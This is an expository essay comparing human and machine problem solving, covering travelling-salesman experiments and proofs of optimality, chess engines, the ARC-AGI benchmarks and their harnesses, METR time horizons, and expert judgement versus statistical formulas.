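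In the largest experiment, reported in *Understanding Human-like Solutions in Combinatorial Optimization via Learning and Search* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 1,107 people drew more than 20 million tours by playing the problem as a game on their own devices. The average excess was 6.2 per cent for 10 cities and 11.0 per cent for 24, well above the 1996 figures for similar maps. But people might do better with more time, since these players took only 3.5 seconds over 10 cities and 8.7 seconds over 24. They had a time limit, nobody told them how long their tours were, and they earned credit for finishing blocks of maps, not for drawing short tours.

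About 139 people drew a tour on each map, and even with 24 cities the best of their tours was on average only 0.3 per cent longer than the shortest possible. This figure measures peak skill, so it is little help to someone who has one driver and no way to measure which of 139 tours is shortest.

### What people seem to do

People seem to work out much of the route from the shape of the map. If each city were a peg in a board, a rubber band stretched around all the pegs would touch only the outermost ones. A shortest tour always visits those outer cities in their order along the band. In the 1996 experiments, 449 of 455 human tours did so too, and only 11 had lines that crossed. The maps became harder as the number of cities inside the band increased, regardless of the total number of cities.

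MacGregor and colleagues built a model of this. It starts with the band around the outer cities, picks a starting point and direction at random, and moves from one outer city to the next. Before each move, it finds the inner city that would add the least length to the current stretch of band. If that city would add less length to another stretch, the model leaves it for later. Otherwise it adds the city to the current stretch and repeats the search. The model's tours were close to people's on average, but its worst tours were better than the worst human ones.

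Dry and colleagues instead favour the idea that people first group neighbouring cities into clusters by eye and then join the clusters, partly because the number of clusters rises in proportion to the number of cities, as human solving time does. Both accounts rely on perception. Ormerod and Chronicle (1999), in *Global perceptual processing in problem solving*, found that the closer a tour was to the shortest possible, the better a figure people judged it to be.

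Yan and colleagues tested two standard programs that start from the rubber band. They report that both programs' tours were less like a typical human tour than another randomly chosen person's tour was. This is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that people start from the band, because the programs' tours shared more links with human tours (57 and 56 per cent) than two people's tours shared with each other (50 per cent). The programs scored low mainly on measures that depend on the order in which a solver visits the cities, and unlike people, they don't build a tour from one end to the other. The shortest tour also shared more links with a person's tour (58 per cent) than another person's tour did, as one would expect if people aim at roughly the same tour and make different mistakes.

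The skill is narrow, however. In *Optimizing and “Pessimizing”*, Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod (2006) asked people to find the *longest* tour instead. The rules are the same and the search is just as large, but people did significantly worse than a program that always went to the farthest unvisited city. People given only a table of travel times, without a map, would presumably lose much of the skill too.

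### How a program proves that a tour is the shortest

Suppose a van has to visit six addresses, three on each side of a river. Any two on the same side are 1 minute apart, and any crossing takes 10 minutes. There are 60 possible tours, and an exact solver finds the fastest without checking them one by one.

The solver begins by making the problem easier, or *relaxing* it. It gives every link between two addresses a number *x*, which would be 1 if the van used the link and 0 if it did not, but which the solver may also set to a fraction. It then solves:

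minimise Σ (minutes on the link) × *x*, where the values of *x* at each address add up to 2 and every *x* lies between 0 and 1.

The values add up to 2 because a van arrives at each address once and leaves it once. Linear programming, a standard method, solves problems of this form efficiently. Every real tour satisfies the rules, so the answer is a *lower bound*, meaning it can't be longer than the shortest tour. For the van, the bound is 6 minutes. The solution that gives this bound has one loop through the three addresses on one bank and a separate loop through the three on the other. It isn't a tour, because the van never crosses the river.

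The solver next adds a *cut*, an extra rule that every real tour obeys and the false answer breaks. For any group of addresses, the values of *x* on the links to the other addresses must add up to at least 2, because the van has to leave the group and come back. With six addresses, all the values of *x* add up to 6. At least 2 of that must now lie on 10-minute crossings, and the rest can lie on 1-minute links, so the bound becomes 2 × 10 + 4 × 1 = 24 minutes. A van can drive a tour in 24 minutes by visiting everything on one bank, crossing, visiting everything on the other and coming back. That tour matches the bound, so no tour can be shorter, and the solver didn't have to check the other 59.

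On harder maps, some fractions remain after the solver has made every cut it can find. It then *branches* by choosing a link, splitting the tours into those that use it and those that do not, and calculating a lower bound on the tour length in each branch. If a branch's bound is at least as long as the best tour found so far, the solver can discard that branch. When no branches remain, the best tour found is the shortest possible. This is guaranteed because a cut never removes a real tour and every tour falls into one of the two branches.

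The largest instance anyone has solved this way has 85,900 points and comes from a circuit-design problem at Bell Laboratories. The solver Concorde finished it in 2005–06, according to the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*. The largest on a road map is a 178-day walk to 81,998 bars in South Korea. The university's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* puts the number of possible tours at roughly a 2 followed by 367,308 zeroes.

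Proving that the Korean tour was the shortest took far longer than finding it. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* recounts that within an hour of receiving the data, the Danish computer scientist Keld Helsgaun had a tour only 0.09 per cent longer than the shortest. His program found the shortest tour the next day but could not guarantee that it was the shortest. Concorde needed about two more months to confirm it, and the whole project used the equivalent of 44 years of computing on one processor core. A smaller map takes far less time. The university's *More Tours of South Korea* records that a desktop computer solved a tour of 383 Korean mountains in 0.88 seconds, about a tenth of the time Yan's players took to draw a tour of 24 cities.

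The proof guarantees the answer, but nobody knows a method that is certain to solve every large map quickly. A tour of 57,912 Dutch monuments, solved in 2021, has far fewer stops than the Korean one but took about twice as much computing. The Waterloo team says that its newer methods may have done well on the Korean tour by luck. A solver that has to answer within seconds may therefore run out of time.

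Even when a program can't prove that its best tour is the shortest, its lower bound limits how much longer than the shortest that tour could be. No one has solved the University of Waterloo's 1,904,711-city *World TSP*, but the bound shows that the best known tour is less than 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest possible. A person who draws a tour by eye may find the shortest one but, without a bound, has no way of knowing.

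### How engines and masters choose a move

A chess program, or *engine*, can rarely search to the end of the game. Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that there were about 10¹²⁰ possible games. An engine instead searches a limited number of moves ahead, scores each position it reaches, and works backwards on the assumption that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the engine. It then picks the move with the best worst-case outcome.

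This is the systematic search that LeCun said people cannot do, and computers also need shortcuts to get far with it. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, looking three moves ahead for each side means 35⁶, or 1.8 billion, final positions. If an engine has found a move that keeps the game level whatever the opponent does, and then finds that another move allows a reply that wins the engine's queen, it can drop the second move without examining the other replies. This shortcut, called *alpha-beta pruning*, never changes the final choice. If the engine looks at the best moves first, it needs to evaluate only about 86,000 of the 1.8 billion positions. Engines also use riskier shortcuts that occasionally miss a good move.

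How a chess program scores positions matters as much as how it searches them. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them with rules its designers had written and tuned. Stockfish, the leading free engine, has used a small neural network to score positions since 2020.

In 2018 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind reported a 1,000-game match between Stockfish and their own program AlphaZero, which had learned by playing against itself. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, yet AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. Good judgement about positions can evidently replace a great deal of search. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues, also at DeepMind, built a network that reached grandmaster strength against people at fast chess without looking ahead. But it had learned from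 10 million games that Stockfish had scored, so much of the search had taken place before the network played.

Human masters rely even more on judging positions. William Chase and Herbert Simon (1973) gave a master, a good club player and a beginner five seconds to look at each position from a real game, then asked them to rebuild it from memory. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces were placed at random, the master's advantage disappeared, although later studies with more players found a small one. The master could take in several pieces as one familiar group, as Cowan's account of working memory would suggest, and had not looked harder or had a better memory in general. Chase and Simon guessed that a master knows about 50,000 such patterns. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had earlier found that top players mainly considered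 better moves than weaker players did, and did not look much further ahead.

Human players and chess engines usually can't prove that a move is best. Researchers have worked out every position with seven or fewer pieces on the board, and an engine can sometimes show that it can force checkmate from a fuller board. In most other positions the engine's score is only an estimate, and nobody has proved whether the opening position is a win or a draw.

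### Ratings, and what a human partner adds

*Elo ratings* predict chess results from the difference between two players' ratings. If one player is rated *D* points higher, the weaker player's expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Magnus Carlsen's official rating was about 2,840 at the end of 2025, and his peak of 2,882, reached in 2014, is the human record. The chess engine Stockfish was rated roughly 3,650 in 2025 on CCRL, a list that volunteers compile by playing engines against each other. Against an opponent rated 800 points higher, Carlsen would be expected to score about one point in a hundred games.

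This calculation isn't valid, though, because people and engines earn their ratings in separate pools of opponents. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so CCRL could add 500 points to every engine's rating without changing the predictions for games between engines. Only games between people and engines could measure the gap, and strong players now seldom play engines without a handicap. The last such games showed that engines were stronger. The world champion Vladimir Kramnik lost 4–2 to the engine Deep Fritz in 2006, and in 2009 an engine on a mobile phone scored nine and a half points out of ten in a tournament in Buenos Aires.

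For a while, people could still improve an engine's play. In 2005 the website Playchess held a freestyle tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Several grandmasters entered with engines, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary computers. Writing in The New York Review of Books in 2010, Kasparov credited their skill in getting the engines to examine the right positions. People have often cited this tournament as evidence that a person and a machine together beat either alone, but it was only one event, played with the engines of 2005.

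Later evidence for teams of people and engines is thinner than the popularity of the story suggests. Kevin Kelly wrote in Wired that in a 2014 freestyle event mixed teams won 53 games and engines alone won 42, but these totals are hard to interpret without the number of games each side played. In the same year Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, lost 3–1 to Stockfish. He had help from an older engine, Rybka, in two of the four games and began the other two a pawn ahead. That match didn't settle whether a person can improve on an engine's play, because Rybka was weaker than Stockfish. The right test would be a long match between a current engine alone and the same engine, on the same hardware, with a person who can overrule it. There seems to be no published match of this kind large enough to detect a small gain.

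Freestyle tournaments have faded, and "freestyle chess" now usually means a different game in which the pieces start in shuffled positions. The closest remaining format is correspondence chess, whose international federation allows engines and gives players days for each move. The great majority of games in recent world championship finals have been draws. A few strong players may still be adding something to their engines' play, but the results can't show this when nearly every game is drawn.

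In some chess positions, a person sees more than an engine does. In 2017 the Penrose Institute published one in which Black has far more pieces but cannot break through White's pawns. Engines at the time scored it as winning for Black, but a patient person can see that White only has to move the king back and forth. Such positions are rare in real games, and a human partner who overrules the engine in ordinary ones will usually make things worse. At normal playing speed, a human partner probably no longer improves a top engine's play.

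People and programs have also worked together on route planning. MacGregor and colleagues cite a 1971 study in which a person working with a program found tours at least as short as those the program found alone, and often shorter. Today, a person cannot improve a tour that Concorde has proved to be the shortest. In their largest computations, the Waterloo researchers still decide when the program should stop making cuts and start branching, but they leave the order of the cities to the program.

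### When the bridge is closed

A proof of optimality applies only to the problem as specified. The Korean tour is the shortest according to a table of more than three billion walking times that a routing program estimated, and by that table no reordering of the stops would save even one second. If the estimates were wrong by one second per leg, all in the same direction, the total walking time would be wrong by nearly 23 hours.

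Even in chess, a search can solve a slightly different problem from the one players face. In one seven-piece position that researchers have solved, the stronger side can force checkmate in 549 moves. The proof leaves out the rule that either player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so in a tournament the game would be a draw.

Omissions like these can matter more when a solver plans deliveries or warns pilots of a collision. Suppose the bridge on the van's 24-minute tour closed this morning, and the nearest other bridge makes each crossing take 15 minutes. The program still returns the same tour with the same proof because nobody has changed its table. The driver reaches the barrier, loses 10 minutes turning back, and finishes in 44 minutes. If somebody had corrected the table, the tour would have taken 34 minutes.

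The table can also leave out what the deliveries are for. The last of the six addresses might be a hospital waiting for blood. The van reaches it after 14 minutes if it drives the tour in one direction, and after 10 minutes in the other. Both tours take 24 minutes, so the program may return either.

A dispatcher who hears on the radio that the bridge is closed knows something the program does not use. Without that news, the dispatcher would send the van to the same bridge. With six addresses, it hardly matters whether the dispatcher changes the table or plans a new tour by hand. With 24, it is better to change the table and run the solver again, if there is time and the software allows it. Hurried tours drawn by eye were 11 per cent too long on average, and the program could still find the shortest tour that avoids the bridge.

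## Puzzles nobody has seen before: the ARC-AGI tests and the breadth of current AI

The route planner and the chess engine both work from rules that people wrote for them. A test of versatility needs problems whose rules the solver has to work out without practice. The AI researcher François Chollet published a set of such problems in 2019, and for several years people did far better than machines on it and its successor. By late 2026 the best AI models had overtaken the average human tester on every version.

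### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to judging a machine's intelligence by its skill at a single task such as a board game. Skill depends heavily on what the designers built in and how much the system practised, so designers with enough data can "buy" as much skill as they like. He defines intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form:

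intelligence = average over tasks of [value of the task × difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system met in training. Prior knowledge is whatever the system already had that helps with the task, and experience is the useful information it received while learning. If two systems reach the same skill but one needed 100 times as much prior knowledge and experience, its score for that task is a hundredth of the other's, other things being equal.

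Like Legg and Hutter's measure, the full formula uses the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly. Somebody also still has to choose the tasks and decide how much each one counts. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only that. A fast learner may also be unreliable, and fast learning matters for safety mainly in situations that nobody has trained for and that leave little time to adapt.

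### One puzzle, worked through

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is now called ARC-AGI-1. He designed its 1,000 tasks by hand, according to *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

This invented example uses black five-by-five grids. In the first pair, the second row of the input has a blue square at its left end and a grey square in the fourth column. In the output, the two black squares between them have turned blue, and the square to the right of the grey one is still black. In the second pair, the middle column has a blue square at the bottom and a grey square at the top, and the three squares between them turn blue. The new grid has a blue square at the right end of the middle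 row and a grey one at the left end.

"Colour two squares" and "spread to the right until something is in the way" both fit the first pair, but the second pair rules them out. "Draw a blue line from the blue square to the grey one" fits both pairs, so the answer is to turn the three middle squares of the row blue. Neither example showed a line running to the left, but most people would not notice that they had gone beyond the examples.

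Countless other rules fit the two pairs equally well. One draws the line unless the blue square is at the right-hand edge, in which case the whole grid turns yellow. A solver can reject this rule only by assuming that simple rules about objects and lines are more likely, because without some such assumption no learning method beats any other across all possible rules. Chollet therefore restricted the tasks to ideas he considered close to innate in people, such as that objects persist and that one shape can be inside another. This makes the comparison fairer to machines that know no language or history. It also means the test covers the kinds of unfamiliar problem that people are well prepared for. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

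### From 3 per cent to 95 on ARC-AGI-2

The best entry in the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the private tasks by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. The best entry in a 2024 contest solved 53.5 per cent. Both figures come from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Chollet co-founded the foundation, a nonprofit usually known as ARC Prize, which now runs the tests. In March 2025 it released ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but needs more steps of reasoning. Its tasks take a person about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the older ones.

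ARC Prize tested the new tasks on more than 400 people without special training. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* records that about nine or ten people attempted each task, and that ARC Prize kept a task only if at least two of them solved it within two attempts. So at least two people solved each task in the set, but the average person solved 60 per cent.

Those two figures are compatible because a task needed only two solvers to be kept. If ten people try a task that only one person in five can solve, the chance that at least two succeed is about 62 per cent. "Humans can solve every task" therefore describes what a group can do between them. The average score is more relevant to someone who has to rely on whichever operator is on duty.

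In spring 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, according to the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. The winner of that year's contest reached 24 per cent. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 per cent and Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4 per cent. By 17 November GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8 per cent, the highest figure in ARC Prize's *Results*.

ARC Prize doubts that these scores measure what it wanted them to. A company can have a model invent new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers by program, and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, a private test puzzle is no longer very new to the model. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* says that something like this has probably happened, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence is a line of reasoning from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received grids of plain numbers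 and no mention of ARC, yet it called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", the colours ARC uses for those numbers. This shows that the model's training included ARC data, but not how much of the score came from it.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games. The player sees a square of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has up to five keys and an undo button, and can click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic idea, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. ARC Prize published 25 of the 135 games as a demonstration and kept the other 110 private. It made the private games harder and deliberately different from the public ones.

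A player's score depends on the number of actions it takes to finish each level, compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the player takes *a*, then:

score for the level = (*h* ÷ *a*)², with a cap slightly above 100 per cent

If the baseline for a level is 10 actions, a program that takes 20 scores 25 per cent and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths, so a player that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40 per cent. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score.

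At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. A program that matched people on the first level of four out of 55 games and finished nothing else would score about the same. The table gives some later results on the 55 private games that ARC Prize uses for commercial models.

| 2026 | Model | Setup | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | official, at launch | 0.50 |
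| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | official | 7.8 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | official | 30.16 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9 |
| November | GPT-6.2 | not stated | 100.00 |

Google and Anthropic also have models at the top alongside GPT-6.2. In ARC Prize's November results, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 99.09 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72 per cent. ARC-AGI-3 remained a hard test for machines for about six months, compared with about five years for ARC-AGI-1.

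### What the two harnesses measure

A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a task. It sends the model what is on the screen, returns the model's chosen move to the task, and determines what the model can remember from one move to the next.

In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly, and published the results in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but the oldest moves also disappeared once the record grew too long. When OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material, its score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. ARC Prize replied that it used one setup without any company's special features to make comparisons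 between models fair, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

By September ARC Prize was reporting both kinds of result. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward whatever notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use the memory features its own developer built, including reasoning that ARC Prize cannot read. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives results for six levels of reasoning effort. Memory evidently mattered far more than extra reasoning. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with the effort set to "none", while its best score on the Standard harness was 62.7 per cent, at maximum effort.

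TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, although the scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7 per cent with Sol's 7.8, which is still an eightfold rise in under two months.

The Provider Adapter is arguably the better test for comparing machines with people, though, because the human testers remembered their reasoning from move to move. A person who forgot it after every move would probably play badly too. Neither harness gave Astra extra tools, such as the ability to write and run its own code.

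Other harnesses can inflate scores without making a model more versatile. Researchers at Duke University built one around a few public games before the launch. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but on another the model scored 0 with or without the harness. Much of the intelligence behind the first result came from the people who designed the harness, just as much of the General Problem Solver's versatility came from the people who wrote its specifications. The Provider Adapter is less open to this objection because its memory features are useful for ordinary work as well as games. But keeping the test games private can't stop a company from training a model on thousands of similar games.

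Some evidence suggests that doing well on one ARC test doesn't carry over to the next. In November, Thinking Machines' model Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, well above the human average of 60 per cent, but 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Part of the difference may come from the harness, which the results page doesn't name. Still, anyone judging the model by its ARC-AGI-2 score alone would have badly overestimated how well it copes with an unfamiliar game.

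### Who counts as human

The human baseline in these comparisons varies nearly as much as the machine scores. ARC Prize originally tested the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 on only two people, who scored 97 and 98 per cent. A separate study of 1,729 paid participants recruited online found averages of 76 per cent on the public training tasks and 64 per cent on the harder public evaluation tasks. Because the task sets differ, the gap is not only a difference between people. Still, a model that scored 80 per cent could have been well above or well below "human level", depending on the study.

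For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered it for the test only if at least two finished it. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, which excludes those who gave up or ran out of time.

momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, calls the claim that people can solve everything and machines almost nothing "basically p-hacking", meaning that the choice of measure guaranteed the result. That is too harsh on the launch results, since a score of half a per cent is poor by any measure. But the complaint about the baseline is right. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's own records that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games. The squaring explains some of this, because a person who finishes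 every level with 40 per cent more actions than the baseline scores only 51 per cent. People who never finish a game pull the average down further.

This bias favoured people when machines were behind, and it makes the later results more impressive. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels and about half as many on average. The baseline represents the typical successful player, so the typical player overall would have done worse. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize described the result as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

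People were still much cheaper. Astra's run at 99.9 per cent cost 18,817 dollars, or about 340 dollars a game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about 13 dollars for each game they attempted, before small bonuses.

ARC Prize says that it is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals. The games also differ from emergencies in that a player who makes a fatal move can restart the level and needs only some extra actions to recover, which encourages learning by trial and error. An operator facing an unfamiliar fault in a chemical plant may not be able to try a valve to see what it does, and no ARC-AGI-3 score measures how well a person or a machine can learn while avoiding actions that can't be undone.

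### Are general AI systems versatile but mediocre?

A general AI model can write a program, summarise a contract and play an unfamiliar game, but like a versatile person, it may still fail often at a particular task.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tests them in a way that separates ability from reliability. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, has a model attempt the same tasks several times, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate changes with the time people needed. The task length at which the model succeeds half the time is its 50 per cent *time horizon*. For Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, this was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a margin of error from under two hours to over twenty. Its 80 per cent time horizon was 27 minutes.

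The curve has roughly the form

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls. METR's two figures for Opus 4.5 give a *b* of about 0.58. On that curve the model would succeed 90 per cent of the time on tasks of about 7 minutes, and 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 7 seconds. The last figure is an extrapolation that METR's tasks can't check, and it shouldn't be taken literally. But it illustrates how little a 50 per cent horizon of nearly five hours says about whether a model is dependable enough for work where one failure in a hundred would be too many.

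These figures don't show that people are more dependable, because METR takes its human times from successful attempts, and skilled people fail at long tasks too. Comparing reliability would require the human failure rate on the same tasks.

Models have also improved a great deal since then. In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50 per cent horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, of 16 hours or more. It warned that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. METR can therefore say that newer models have longer horizons, but not how much longer, and the estimate does not show how often they fail at shorter tasks.

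A general model can give different answers to the same question, much as insurance underwriters disagree with one another about the same case. More recent evidence comes from a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, which asks a model to answer questions from real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra, its newest model, answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). It got each of the other questions wrong at least once, so its average accuracy on a single attempt can't have been above 92.5 per cent. The figure dates from the same month as the model's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

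Performance also varies from one kind of task to another. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure this by drawing on the tests psychologists use on people. They divided mental ability into ten equally weighted areas, including mathematics, reading and writing, working memory, vision and speed. A score of 100 per cent would mean matching a well-educated adult in all ten. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57 per cent. It got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new information in long-term memory.

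The total leaves out most of what a designer would want to know. A system that scored 57 per cent in every area would be mediocre throughout, whereas GPT-5 was excellent at some things and incapable of others. Weighting the areas equally is also a choice, and an employer who needed somebody to remember last week's instructions would give memory far more weight. Astra's results with the two harnesses suggest that memory still mattered a year later, although developers had by then found ways around part of the problem.

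Newer models remain uneven. In November 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis's overall index, according to *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). It scored highest on four of the index's nine tests, but was behind Claude Opus 5.5 at programming and behind three other models on knowledge work. It also came first on a test that rewards correct recall and penalises invented answers, scoring 54 on a scale from −100 to +100.

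Research is a harder test of versatility because the problem isn't fully specified. The solver has to decide which experiment would answer the question and whether the answer is any good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave the research questions behind two unpublished papers to AI *agents*, which are models that can run programs and work through a long task by themselves. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

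Two papers are a small sample, and the judges already had their own answers to the questions. They might also reject a competent human outsider's work, and a blind experiment that mixed such work with the agents' would help settle this. The study also used models from before Astra. Even so, the agents' difficulty was not in carrying out a well-defined job, although that is where we would expect it from the old complaint about versatile solvers.

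The best general models are versatile and do better than most people on many tasks, but their failures are hard to predict from their successes. "Versatile but mediocre" is therefore a poor description of them. Their versatility also weakens one argument for giving people the final say, which is that people can handle a wider range of problems. That range is a clear advantage over a narrow machine such as a collision-warning system, but a much smaller one over a machine that can learn an unfamiliar game in half as many moves as a person. In the second case, who should decide depends more on how often the person and the machine are each wrong about the kind of decision being made.

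## Expert judgement against statistical rules, and when an override pays

Psychologists were comparing the errors of people and machines on the same decisions long before today's AI models existed. In most of their studies, the machine was a formula that a clerk could work out by hand. In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty of these studies, in which experts and a formula predicted the same outcome, such as a student's grades or whether a released prisoner would reoffend. In *clinical* prediction a person weighs the information mentally, and in *statistical* prediction a fixed rule combines it. Kahneman and Klein point out in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that the formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only some of the information the experts had.

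In 2000 William Grove and colleagues published a much larger count, a meta-analysis of 136 studies of health and human behaviour. They put the results on a common scale and treated a difference as substantial if it was about as large as the gap between 60 and 50 per cent accuracy. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than the experts on average. They were substantially better in 63 studies (46 per cent), the experts were substantially better in 8 (6 per cent), and the two were about equal in the other 65. Other ways of analysing the data raised the experts' share to as much as 16 per cent. In most of the 8 studies they won, the experts had more information than the formula. Experience made little difference, and the experts did relatively worse when they had interview data.

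In nearly half of the studies, experts and formulas predicted about equally well, although people sometimes cite this research as though formulas always win. When the two are equally accurate, the formula is still the better choice in practice because it is cheaper.

### Formulas with crude weights

A typical formula in this research multiplies each piece of information by a weight and adds the results. Statisticians usually choose the weights that best fit past cases. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), examined what happens when all the weights are equal.

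One of Dawes's examples compares two applicants to a graduate programme. The first has an entrance exam score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and the second has 680 and 3.7. Plausible applicants have exam scores from about 500 to 800 and grade averages from 3.0 to 4.0. The first applicant is therefore 83 per cent of the way up the exam range and 30 per cent of the way up the grade range, while the second is at 60 and 70 per cent. With equal weights, the second applicant ranks higher, averaging 65 to the first's 57. Dawes put the variables on a common scale with standard deviations instead of ranges, but the principle is the same.

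The table gives the average correlation between prediction and outcome in five studies that Dawes summarised. A correlation of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means prediction no better than chance. For the random weights, Dawes and a colleague fixed only the direction of each variable, so that better grades always counted in an applicant's favour.

| Outcome | Human judges | Formula imitating each judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to past cases |
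|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by professors | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Equal weights beat the human judges in every row. They also beat the fitted weights in three of the four rows that allow a comparison, because weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect chance patterns in the data. Dawes recommends fitting weights only with at least about 15 to 20 past cases for each variable. The exact weights matter less than one would expect. If two variables are uncorrelated, a formula that counts the first twice as much as the second still has a correlation of 0.80 with a formula that does the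 reverse.

The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Graduate students made the predictions in the second and third rows, so only the first and fourth clearly concern experts, and the admissions committee's correlation of 0.19 in the fourth is based on 23 students. The formulas were also not very accurate. When told that a formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.4 with later ratings and the committee's had 0.2, a dean replied, "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes answered that a better prediction is still better, which is right if somebody has to choose among the applicants anyway. But a formula can beat experts at a hard prediction and still be too unreliable for work where mistakes kill people.

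### Why the formulas win

Dawes's explanation is that experts are good at knowing what to look for and bad at combining what they find. In a 1972 study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each, and then rated how severe the disease was. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a formula that combined the features the doctors had recorded did.

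The main problem with combining information mentally is inconsistency. Lewis Goldberg showed this in 1970 with 29 clinical psychologists who tried to tell neurosis from psychosis using personality tests. He fitted a formula to each psychologist's judgements, so it imitated that person's habits, including their mistakes. For 26 of the 29, the formula was more accurate than the psychologist.

If a person's judgements consist of a steady policy plus random noise, then

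accuracy of the judgements = accuracy of the policy × √(agreement between two judgements of the same cases)

where all three quantities are correlations. A formula that imitates the person keeps the policy and removes the noise. In the Illinois study the judges had a correlation of 0.33 with the outcome and their imitations 0.50. Noise alone would explain the gap if a judge who rated the same applicants twice agreed with himself or herself at a correlation of about 0.44. The insurance underwriters who disagreed about the same case show a related kind of noise, between people instead of within one person.

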